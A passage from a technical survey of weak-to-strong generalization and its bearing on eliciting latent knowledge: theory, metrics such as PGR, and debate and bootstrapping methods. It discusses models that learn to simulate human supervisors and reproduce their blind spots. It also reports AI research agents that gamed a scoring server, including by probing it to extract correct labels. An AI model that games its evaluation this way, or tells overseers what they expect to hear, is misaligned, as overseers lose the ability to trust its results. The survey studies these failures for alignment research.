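
Their result on naive training is negative. They describe it as fitting the weak labels while staying near the original model, with a strength $\eta$ that the experimenter can set. If $\epsilon_w^2$ and $\epsilon_s^2$ are the squared biases of the weak supervisor and the original strong model, then

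$$\text{expected error} \ge \frac{\epsilon_w^2 + \eta^2\epsilon_s^2}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

The full bound has another term that is never negative. With $\eta = 0$, the student takes on all the supervisor's bias, and with a very large $\eta$ it keeps its own. If both squared biases are 1, the best choice is $\eta = 1$, where the right side is still 0.5, and more data would not help. Random noise in the labels is less of a problem, since a student trained with $\eta = 0$ would be inefficient but unbiased.

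They propose having the strong model rewrite the labels before training. The developer puts several weakly labeled examples in the original strong model's prompt, has it answer new questions, and fine-tunes it on those answers. The strong model should infer the target concept from the examples but use its own, more accurate version of it. In the theorem, the error from choosing the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt.

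One assumption in this proof excludes the human simulator. The concepts are orthogonal vectors, and the supervisor's vector must be orthogonal to every concept except the target. The weak labels may therefore match the target concept imperfectly, as long as they don't resemble any other concept.

Suppose instead that one of the strong model's concepts is "answer as this kind of person would". A person's labels would fit that concept better than they fit the truth, so the inference meant to find the target would favor imitation, and more examples would strengthen that preference. Because of the difference in imitation saliency, a strong model is more likely to have such a concept for people than for a small model like Falcon-7B.

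Latent knowledge also has a narrower meaning in this theoretical model than in ELK. The strong model has latent knowledge if the target rule is one of the rules in its mixture, or a weighted average of them, so it must already be able to produce the desired answers in some contexts. The SmartVault's predictor can't do this in any context, because it outputs only footage.

A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), weakens the case for rewriting labels. It shows that in a more general version of the model, both naive training and rewriting leave errors that more data cannot remove. Rewriting fails because the strong model usually keeps giving some weight to the wrong concepts.

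The follow-up also describes a procedure that does converge on the truth. It estimates the separate concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, then matches them up. It uses the weak labels to set how often to use each concept, and the strong model to determine how to answer for each one. Somerstep and colleagues consider the procedure idealized and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

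Matching works only if each concept in the weak labels is clearly closer to its true counterpart than to any other. If developers can match only against the strong model's own concepts, a concept that imitates the labeller would be the closest, so even this idealized method would select the human simulator.

### Eliciting a feature

The theories so far mostly treat the student's representation as given. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that training on weak labels can make the student learn the right internal feature. They study reward models, represented as small two-layer neural networks. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction in input space.

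Pretraining gives the strong model the low-dimensional region that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. In this setup, "latent knowledge" means this partial knowledge. The weak model specializes in a single task. During training, the strong model generates inputs from the region for that task, the weak model scores them, and the strong model updates its weights using a transformed version of the scores.

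Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the neurons for this task will point almost exactly in the right direction. The number of training steps this takes depends on the dimension of the region, not of the whole input space. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional region, the relevant neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) within 10,000 steps.

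The proof assumes that every neuron in the weak model already points close to the true direction. The weak model's errors partly limit the accuracy that the proof guarantees for the strong model, so the result does not show that the strong model becomes more accurate than the weak model on the task. The strong model surpasses the weak model because it learns the task while keeping its pretrained features for other tasks, which the weak model never had.

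Keeping those features matters for ELK because ARC requires the model to remain good at its original task. But a supervisor who already tracks the right feature more or less knows the answer. A person watching tampered footage tracks whether the screen shows a diamond, not whether the diamond is there. If the strong model also represents what the screen shows, the same training process would presumably align it with that feature instead.

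*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) also studies how a student learns features from weak labels, but its strong model is not pretrained, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit.

### Assumptions that fail for a good model of humans

For a student that can predict its human supervisor well, the assumptions that prevent imitation mostly fail.

| Theory | What prevents imitation | Would it hold for a student that predicts humans well? |
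|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | The student cannot represent the supervisor's function | No |
| Lang and colleagues | Wrongly labeled questions have correctly labeled neighbors | For isolated slips, but not for misconceptions that affect whole neighborhoods |
| Somerstep and colleagues | The weak labels resemble no concept except the target | No, if answering like the supervisor is one of the student's concepts |
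| Awano and Suzuki | The supervisor already tracks nearly the right feature | Only on questions where people are already close to the truth |

Several other assumptions could still hold, including that the set of functions is convex, that neighboring questions have similar answers, and that the model already has the target concept. These assumptions do not rule out the human simulator, which can satisfy them as easily as the direct translator can.

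Limits on training can prevent imitation even when the student could represent its teacher perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier proofs assume the student has, including greater capacity, different regularization and early stopping, and examines whether any such advantage is necessary. In its first setting, teacher and student fit the same kind of linear model without regularization, and the student trains to convergence on new inputs labeled by the teacher. With enough of those inputs, the labels would determine the teacher's function exactly and the student would copy it, so any gain over the teacher must come from a shortage of labels.

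*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that how much the student improves on the teacher depends on when training stops. It studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and whose strength depends on their width. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times and target functions, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

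Early stopping could in principle work with a human supervisor too, but pretraining on human text may make a common misconception as quick to learn as the correct answer.

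## Measuring whether the student learned the truth or the supervisor

PGR depends on three overall scores, so it reflects how many questions the student got right but not which ones. To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, an experimenter has to look at the questions the supervisor got wrong, and especially at its systematic errors.

### Two students with the same PGR

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the supervisor gets 700 right. Of its 300 errors, 200 are random slips and 100 are systematic, perhaps because of a misconception. The ceiling model gets every question right.

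Student A has learned the supervisor's rule. The supervisor's slips can't be predicted from the questions, so A doesn't reproduce them, but it repeats all 100 systematic errors. Student B has learned the correct rule imperfectly and gets 10% of the questions in each group wrong.

| Questions | Number | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 700 | 700 | 630 |
| Random slips | 200 | 200 | 180 |
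| Systematic errors | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both students score 90%, so both have a PGR of (90 − 70)/(100 − 70), or 0.67. But A scores 0% on the systematic errors, while B scores 90%. A simulates a careful version of its supervisor, and B is an imperfect translator. If the systematic errors were thefts that a human viewer would miss, A would report none of them and B would report nine in ten.

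PGR does limit how much copying is possible. A student that repeats a supervisor's error gets that question wrong, so it cannot have copied more errors than it makes. If $s$ is the student's score and $w$ the supervisor's, then

$$\text{share of supervisor errors copied} \le \frac{1-s}{1-w}$$

When the ceiling is 100%, the right side equals 1 − PGR. In the example, this limit is one third, and A reaches it. With a lower ceiling, the student could have copied some of the supervisor's errors even with a PGR of 1. For example, if the supervisor scores 70% and both the student and the ceiling model score 90%, the student could have copied up to a third of the supervisor's errors.

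### Agreement on the supervisor's errors

A better diagnostic is to measure how often the student agrees with the supervisor, separately on the questions the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. Student A repeats 100 of the supervisor's 300 errors and makes no others. Student B repeats 30, or 10%, which is no evidence of imitation because B is also wrong on 10% of the questions the supervisor got right.

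A difference like this can also arise because some questions are hard for every model. The experimenter can allow for this by counting only questions that the ceiling model answers correctly, as in the 28.1% figure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The same paper reports that students return to their original answers more often on unseen questions than on training questions. Measuring copying on test questions may therefore understate how many of the supervisor's answers the student learned in training.

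Many papers report only overall agreement, $G$. For yes-or-no questions, that is enough to work out the copied errors as a share of all questions:

$$\text{copied errors} = \frac{G + 1 - w - s}{2}$$

A agrees with the supervisor on 800 questions, and B agrees on 660. The formula gives 10% of the test for A and 3% for B, matching the 100 and 30 errors counted above.

Burns and colleagues split the test questions by whether the supervisor had answered them correctly. When they added the auxiliary confidence loss on the language tasks, students agreed with the supervisor significantly less often, mainly because the students repeated fewer of its mistakes.

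In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's true accuracy. The OpenAI team concluded that these students fitted the correct concept better than they fitted their training labels. On yes-or-no questions, agreement is lower than accuracy whenever a student copies fewer than half of its supervisor's errors. Student A does this, with 80% agreement and 90% accuracy, so the result doesn't rule out that a student is simulating a careful supervisor.

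Agreement on errors can also miss a simulator if the experimenter doesn't separate the types of error. A student that repeated 30 systematic errors and no slips would have the same 10% figure as B, but it would score only 70% on the systematic cases. An experimenter who planted the errors can separate them easily. If the supervisor is a small model, the experimenter could train several copies of it on different samples of correct labels. Mistakes that most copies make are probably systematic, while a mistake that only one copy makes is closer to a slip. This division is rough, since a student might still learn the quirks of one copy.

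### Which answers to check

Correct labels are expensive on hard questions, so it is tempting to check only the questions on which student and supervisor disagree. These are the only questions that affect the difference between their scores. But this check would favor the wrong student in the example:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the supervisor | 200 | 340 |
| Student right when they disagree | 200 (100%) | 270 (79%) |
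| Supervisor errors among their agreements | 100 | 30 |

A looks perfect if we check only its disagreements with the supervisor, because all its copied errors are on questions where the two agree. A fair check therefore has to sample agreements too.

A few correct labels may be enough for some decisions. Li and Cai study how to choose and weight several supervisors when the student is a linear model and the loss is squared error. They find that the number of correct labels needed depends on the number of independent ways in which the resulting students differ, which is always less than the number of supervisors. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. But their goal is a low average error. Finding out whether a student repeats a rare misconception requires correct labels for questions that involve it.

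### Comparison with an open imitator

Another diagnostic compares the student with a model deliberately trained to predict the supervisor. The experimenter trains a fresh copy of the strong model on as many weak labels as possible, stopping when it agrees most with the supervisor on held-out questions.

In the example, an ideal imitator would predict the supervisor's systematic errors but not its slips. Like student A, it would agree with the supervisor on 80% of questions and be right on 90%. A's answers would match the imitator's on all 1,000 questions, while B's would match on 820, with B and the imitator both right on 810 and both wrong on 10.

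We can also use the imitator to judge how informative the test is. If even a model trained to predict the supervisor's errors cannot do so, the student had little opportunity to become a simulator, and a high PGR is weak evidence that it would avoid simulating a more predictable supervisor. The result is much more informative if the imitator predicts the errors well and the student still answers those questions correctly.

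Naive training differs from training an open imitator only in how much data the model sees and when training stops, so a naive student should become more like the imitator as training continues.

### Drift towards the supervisor during training

The training curves described earlier are a sign that the student first learned the task and then increasingly learned the supervisor's version of it. Accuracy often rose and then fell when the gap between the models was large, but typically rose until the end when they were close in size. The fall isn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen repeatedly, because accuracy began to drop well before the students had seen all the data.

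Burns and colleagues estimate that stopping training at the most accurate point would raise PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. These estimates may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy accuracy curve is partly due to chance.

For the language tasks, the team also tried stopping when the student agreed best with the weak labels on held-out questions, which requires no correct labels. This left PGR about 10 points below its value at the best stopping point, so it recovered only about a third of the 15 points lost by training to the end. The confidence loss reduced this shortfall. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping by true accuracy beat stopping by weak-label agreement by about 15 points with naive training and roughly 5 with the confidence loss.

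Stopping training when true accuracy is highest requires the correct labels, which weak-to-strong training is supposed to do without, so it isn't a usable method. Choosing the stopping point on the test questions also inflates the test score.

Checking accuracy only on questions that people can judge would not solve this problem, because the reporter could change from a direct translator into a human simulator and still answer all of those questions correctly.

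*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers theoretical support for stopping early in general, concluding from its error bounds that strong models should avoid excessive training on weak labels. But a shortage of weak labels can preserve a student's advantage even when training runs to completion, as in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

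A student's accuracy can fall during fine-tuning because it is learning to imitate its supervisor or because fine-tuning is damaging it in other ways. To distinguish these causes, the experimenter can plot separate accuracy curves for the questions the supervisor got right and the ones it got wrong. A fall only on the questions it got wrong means the student is learning to copy the supervisor's errors, while a fall on both means the student is getting worse at the task itself.

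### Weaknesses of the ratio

PGR also has problems unrelated to which reporter the student became. The most common is a small gap between supervisor and ceiling performance, which made some of the preference results described earlier so extreme.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports a PGR of 127% for a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek student that correctly answered 21.8% of 500 competition mathematics problems. The published figures imply that its supervisor scored about 11.4% and the ceiling was about 19.6%, so the student beat the ceiling by about 2.2 points, or 11 problems.

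A rough standard error shows how uncertain such a result is:

$$\text{SE(PGR)} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \text{PGR}^2\,\sigma_c^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\sigma_w^2}}{c-w}$$

Here $c$ is the ceiling score, and $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard errors of the student, ceiling and supervisor scores. With 500 problems, these are about 1.8, 1.8 and 1.4 points. The standard error of PGR is then about 0.36, so a PGR of 1.27 is compatible with a true value of 1 or less. The formula treats the three scores as independent, but all the models answered the same problems. Repeatedly resampling the problems and recalculating all three scores would give a better estimate, but it would still leave out differences between training runs.

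Changing the supervisor changes PGR even if the student's score stays the same. Suppose the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%. PGR is 0.5 with a supervisor at 70% and 0.75 with one at 50%. PGR is therefore a poor way to compare supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) likewise found that differences in PGR between its weak models gave no meaningful insight.

A negative PGR normally means that the student did worse than its supervisor, and a PGR above 1 means that it beat the ceiling. If the supervisor outscores the ceiling, both meanings reverse. For example, with a supervisor at 72% and a ceiling at 70%, a student at 74% has a PGR of −1, while a student at 68% has a PGR of 2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in this situation.

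### A ceiling that is too low

If training on correct labels fails to bring out everything the strong model knows, PGR is too high. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 80%, and the measured ceiling is 85%, which gives a PGR of 0.67. If better training would have raised the ceiling to 95%, PGR should have been 0.4.

This happened in OpenAI's reward-modeling experiments. The team tried an extra training step in which models learned to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without seeing which responses people preferred. The step also improved models trained on correct preference labels, so the original ceiling had been below what the model could do. When Burns and colleagues recalculated the ceiling with this step included, PGR still rose by roughly 10–20%.

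The training method can change what the ceiling means. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses a strong model trained by reinforcement learning as its ceiling, while its weakly supervised student learns by imitating a weak model's written reasoning. Its ratio, Reasoning Gap Recovered, has the same form as PGR but measures how well this imitation substitutes for reinforcement learning, so it isn't directly comparable with a PGR based on fine-tuning with correct labels.

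A ceiling can also be too high for the purposes of ELK. In the experiments of *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the average PGR would fall from 0.46 to 0.33 if the ceiling were the estimated accuracy of a student that combines both models' strengths. But the goal of ELK is to elicit only what the strong model knows, so a student shouldn't lose credit for not learning what only its supervisor knew.

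*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the weakly supervised student with a strong model trained directly on the small set of correct labels used to train the supervisor. If the directly trained model does better, there is little practical reason to train on weak labels. A similar comparison would be useful in ELK, where people can label easy cases correctly and might do better to train the reporter on those alone.

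Le and colleagues use an additional baseline to separate the effect of weak labels from the difficulty of moving to a new dataset. They compare each student with two strong models, one trained on correct labels from the student's original dataset and the other on correct labels from the new dataset. On unfamiliar preference datasets, naive students scored on average 6.37 points below the models trained on the new dataset. Models trained on correct labels from the original datasets scored 5.22 points below, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the students' gap. A low score on unfamiliar questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the student learned to simulate its supervisor.

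### AI agents that optimized PGR

A metric's weaknesses matter more when someone optimizes it directly. Wen and colleagues tested how far AI agents could raise PGR on the pair of Qwen models described earlier, where the best hand-tuned method had reached 0.23.

Wen and colleagues gave each of nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 its own workspace, along with a shared forum for findings and a shared store of code. The agents could propose training methods, run experiments and submit predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions an unlimited number of times. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction.

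The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences after five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without separate starting directions soon converged on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human baseline.

The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents had unlimited submissions. They could keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions, so the score was no longer an independent measure of success. In one extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, picked the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

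Results on new tasks are better evidence that the methods work. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, changing settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

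The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. The trial tested only one method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so it doesn't show that the other methods would fail at that scale.

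Several agents found ways to raise PGR without improving weak-to-strong training. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On coding problems, agents wrote and ran tests to find out which programs worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct solutions.

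Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would change its answer to only one test question and resubmit. If PGR rose, the new answer was correct, and if it fell, the old one was. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least certain about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. According to Anthropic, they detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Tests on unfamiliar questions didn't reliably expose the tricks either, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on harder test sets for the same subjects.

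An agent that runs a program to see whether it works finds the correct answer without eliciting anything from the strong student. PGR gives full credit for that answer, so a high score is evidence of elicitation only if someone has checked how the method obtained it. Even without gaming, the chat result could not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because on preference data the simulator could also have a PGR close to 1.

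## Methods that change the training data

Naive training rewards a student for copying its supervisor's errors because the labels contain them. Developers can try to change this by choosing different questions or getting better labels. Christiano and colleagues considered several such strategies for ELK and described how training could still fail to produce a direct translator under each one. Some of these strategies closely resemble weak-to-strong methods.

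| ARC's strategy | ARC's counterexample | Closest weak-to-strong methods |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on questions that people answer confidently | A reporter that answers as a human viewer would | Easy-to-hard training, confidence filtering |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | A reporter that reasons as well as possible within the best model of the world that people could be taught | Debate, bootstrapping |
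| Have the vault's operator label the scenes | A reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of | Apparently none |
| Have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | The new model may have no concept of a diamond | Apparently none |

An experiment tests one of the first three counterexamples only if it includes questions that the bad reporter and the direct translator would answer differently.

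### Training on easy questions

Burns and colleagues used a close equivalent of ARC's baseline strategy when they trained models only on easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training data, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but gained nothing on puzzles rated 2000 or above.

The failure on hard puzzles may be a form of human simulation, but it is a failure of elicitation only if the model knew the right move. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of difficulty for the model, because they reflect how hard people find the whole puzzle, while the model has to predict only the first move.

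The language tasks have no human difficulty ratings, so the team defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. Harder training examples generally helped, but large models trained only on easy ones often did well. In a preliminary test, the team had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and trained students on the easiest 30% or 50%. These students generalized very well to the harder questions. But the ranking was unreliable because GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context may have made some of them easy for small models. If the "easy" set contained many hard questions, the result is too optimistic.

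Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found much stronger generalization. They used school science questions, high-school and college exam questions, trivia and math word problems, and separated easy from hard by seven measures, including grade level and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama 2 70B. They measured success by the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

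$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

All three scores are for hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the data the model learned from, and "unsupervised" is the model's score with a plain prompt and no training. If a model scores 60% untrained, 68% after easy data and 70% after hard data, SGR is 0.8. Unlike PGR, SGR does not count ability the model showed before training.

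SGR was usually between 70% and 100% across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and several training methods, including prompting with a few examples. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out knowledge and skills that the model can use at any level of difficulty. They also found that performance may start to decline when test questions are much harder than training questions.

These results are encouraging for ARC's baseline strategy, but they don't test the counterexample to it. People with the right education can answer the hard questions, so a reporter that simulated an expert would do as well as a direct translator. The chess result is a reason not to assume that the same generalization will extend to questions most people get wrong.

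Tests that give the model a plausible alternative to the truth are more informative, and their results are mixed. Probes trained on easy questions recovered most of the gap in Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, but training on an easier task did not work reliably against the misleading features that Canavan and colleagues planted.

### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

A developer who doesn't know which questions are easy can keep only those the supervisor is confident about. Burns and colleagues trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the weak supervisor was most confident about.

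Filtering should help meet the earlier condition for a truthful reporter to win, $N\varepsilon c < B$. It reduces the number of labels, $N$, and, if confidence tracks accuracy, the error rate, $\varepsilon$. Keeping a tenth of the labels and halving the error rate would cut the reward for imitation, $N\varepsilon c$, to a twentieth.

The supervisors' confidence usually tracked their accuracy, but filtering helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. The benefit disappeared in both chess and the language tasks once label accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

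One likely reason is that filtering also removes hard questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that simply discarding wrong labels can make the remaining questions less useful and weaken the student on hard problems. Its two-stage method is designed to improve both the labels and the questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, it recovered significantly more of the gap than naive training did.

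Filtering is also a poor defense against misconceptions. A person who misunderstands a subject may be as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so the filter could keep the systematic errors that best identify a human simulator. An experimenter could test this by planting errors on questions where the supervisor is confident.

### Quality against quantity

Developers with a limited budget can buy many cheap labels or fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. A correct label cost ten times as much as a weak one. They trained the student first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

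The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three language tasks, and the mix of labels that produced it.

| Budget in units | Accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a small budget, because a few dozen correct labels were not enough to train the student. Buying only correct labels worked best with a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At 257 units, if 90% of the labels in a mixture were weak, they would account for only about half the spending.

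Two refinements helped at some budgets. Putting two labeled examples in every prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points. With a budget of 257 units, buying the correct labels for the examples where the student was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. The confidence loss was not particularly effective.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's latent knowledge, but they elicited most of Llama 3 70B's. Ten labels were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy, though its earlier training may have made the answers to these questions especially easy to elicit.

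This trend is encouraging for ARC's approach to label errors, which can tolerate a higher error rate when a method needs fewer labels. Similarly, Hase and colleagues argue that easy questions can be better training data than hard ones if they are cheaper or their labels contain fewer errors.

But a developer can trade label quantity for quality only where someone can produce correct labels at some price, and ELK is mainly about questions where nobody can. A developer who buys correct labels for easier questions is following ARC's baseline strategy, so ARC's counterexample still applies. Mallen and Belrose consider it unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts. They also did not study how to reach accuracy above 99%, because their benchmarks were not reliable enough to measure it.

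### Better supervisors through debate

ARC's second strategy is to improve the labels by helping people understand more. AI assistants would propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and people would use what they learned to label scenes they couldn't label before. Proposals for training such assistants include debate, in which two models argue before a judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can check them.

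Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these methods produce honest and capable assistants. In their counterexample, the predictor is trained by gradient descent, which keeps whatever improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could explain why. Turning the same knowledge into something people can follow might take far more computation. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that also explains why each protein folds as it does.

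ARC wants a solution that requires only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, the assistants may teach people a great deal, but not everything the predictor knows. A bad reporter could then answer questions using the best understanding people had reached. It would fit every label and still miss tampering that can be detected only with the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

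*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early combination of debate and weak-to-strong training. Two models argue over whether an answer to a SciQ question is correct, and the weak model labels the answer after reading their final arguments. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, developed the idea further, using Qwen-7B as supervisor and Qwen-14B as both debater and student:

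1. **Debate.** Two copies of the strong model argue for opposing answers over three turns.
2. **Train the supervisors.** The experimenter adds the transcripts to the training questions and fine-tunes the weak model on correct labels. Four supervisors each train on a different set of debates.
3. **Train the student.** The supervisors label new questions, and the strong model trains on the average of their predictions.

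The table compares the students' accuracy, in percent, under naive training and with debate.

| Task | Weak score | Naive student | Debate, one supervisor | Debate, four supervisors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Anthropic preferences | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

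On SciQ, PGR rose from 0.44 to 0.76, but the student's accuracy rose by only 1.1 points because the two models were so close in ability. The preference result, a PGR of 0.70, means very little because every score in that row, including the ceiling, is about what guessing would give on a balanced yes-or-no task.

Debate with a single supervisor barely improved on naive training. Four supervisors that shared the same transcripts were only slightly better than one, so most of the benefit came from averaging over different debates. Longer debates didn't help, and accuracy fell after the third turn, apparently because the debaters had trouble with long transcripts.

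PGR in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reflects both better labels and the student's generalization beyond them. The weak score comes from a supervisor without debate, so a student could raise its PGR just by copying a supervisor better informed by the debates. To measure how far the student generalizes beyond its labels, an experimenter would need to compare it with the supervisors that had read the debates.

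### When debate improves the labels

In much of the earlier research on debate, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, so their quotations gave the judge missing facts. In the standard protocol, however, a weak supervisor has the whole question but may not understand it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found mixed results for debate when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

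*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate succeeds and when it fails. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer, an equally strong critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is consultancy, where the judge hears only the proposer. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. The researchers could check answers by running tests or comparing grids, without relying on human opinion.

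Debate improved the judge's labels in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate did not help. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A developer could check both conditions in advance, but only on questions with known answers.

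A critic can also mislead the judge. For the successful Qwen pairing in the team's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference may arise because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but a judge that follows a strong critic will sometimes adopt its mistakes. If the student and critic come from the same model, the labels may contain errors that the student is likely to make anyway, and weak-to-strong training has little chance of correcting them.

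These tests measured label quality without training a student on the labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate during reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts stayed more accurate through training when a second debater replied to the first, and more accurate still when the first could respond to that reply. The three setups ranked in the same order on the trained model's own accuracy.

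When the judge was at full strength, the extra reply gave no advantage. Elasky and colleagues had likewise found that a single critique provided nearly all of debate's benefit, but had not used the verdicts for training. Replies may matter more when a model is trained to persuade a weak judge. This experiment is closer to the SmartVault than standard weak-to-strong training is, because training optimizes against the judge, much as the planner optimizes against the reporter.

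These experiments measure whether debate can make a weak judge more accurate. ARC was willing to assume that it can, so the experiments do not test ARC's counterexample. A test would need questions that the strong model can answer but that no feasible debate can explain to the judge, along with an independent source of correct answers. The experimenter could train the student on labels from successful debates and then score it on those questions.

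### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Developers could also bootstrap supervision by aligning a model slightly more capable than people, using it to supervise a more capable one, and so on. Iterated amplification also uses each generation of AI to help train the next, but people stay involved by working with AI assistants on parts of a task. Weak-to-strong bootstrapping is simpler because each model just labels data for the next.

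Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess with two intermediate models between the weakest supervisor and the final student, and a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept improving as the final student grew, whereas it had leveled off with naive training.

An invented example shows why small steps can help. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, and the ceilings of three successively larger models are 50%, 60% and 70%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly, with a PGR of 0.1, that model scores 43%. If each model instead trains the next largest, and each step has a PGR of 0.5, the three models score 45%, 52.5% and 61.25%, and the overall PGR is 0.71.

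In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. The team found this unsurprising, because naive PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap between supervisor and student grew. Yet if every step on reward modeling had kept a PGR of 0.1, three equal steps would have recovered about 19% of the gap, nearly twice as much as a single step. The later steps must have recovered less, or the intermediate models were unevenly spaced. Students close to their supervisors in size also copy more of the supervisors' errors, and in bootstrapping those errors become labels for the next model.

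Accumulating errors are a serious problem for ELK because if the first model learns to simulate people, it will pass on their misconceptions as labels, and training will likewise reward every later model for copying them. Bootstrapping experiments can measure how errors accumulate, but those run so far don't test ARC's counterexample, because people could be taught what they need to know to answer the questions.

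### Labels from the operator

Neither Burns and colleagues nor the papers on debate and label budgets tried ARC's other two data strategies. One is to use labels from a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool other viewers. This fails against a simulator that checks for every trick a person could devise, because such a simulator misses one of these tricks only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong.

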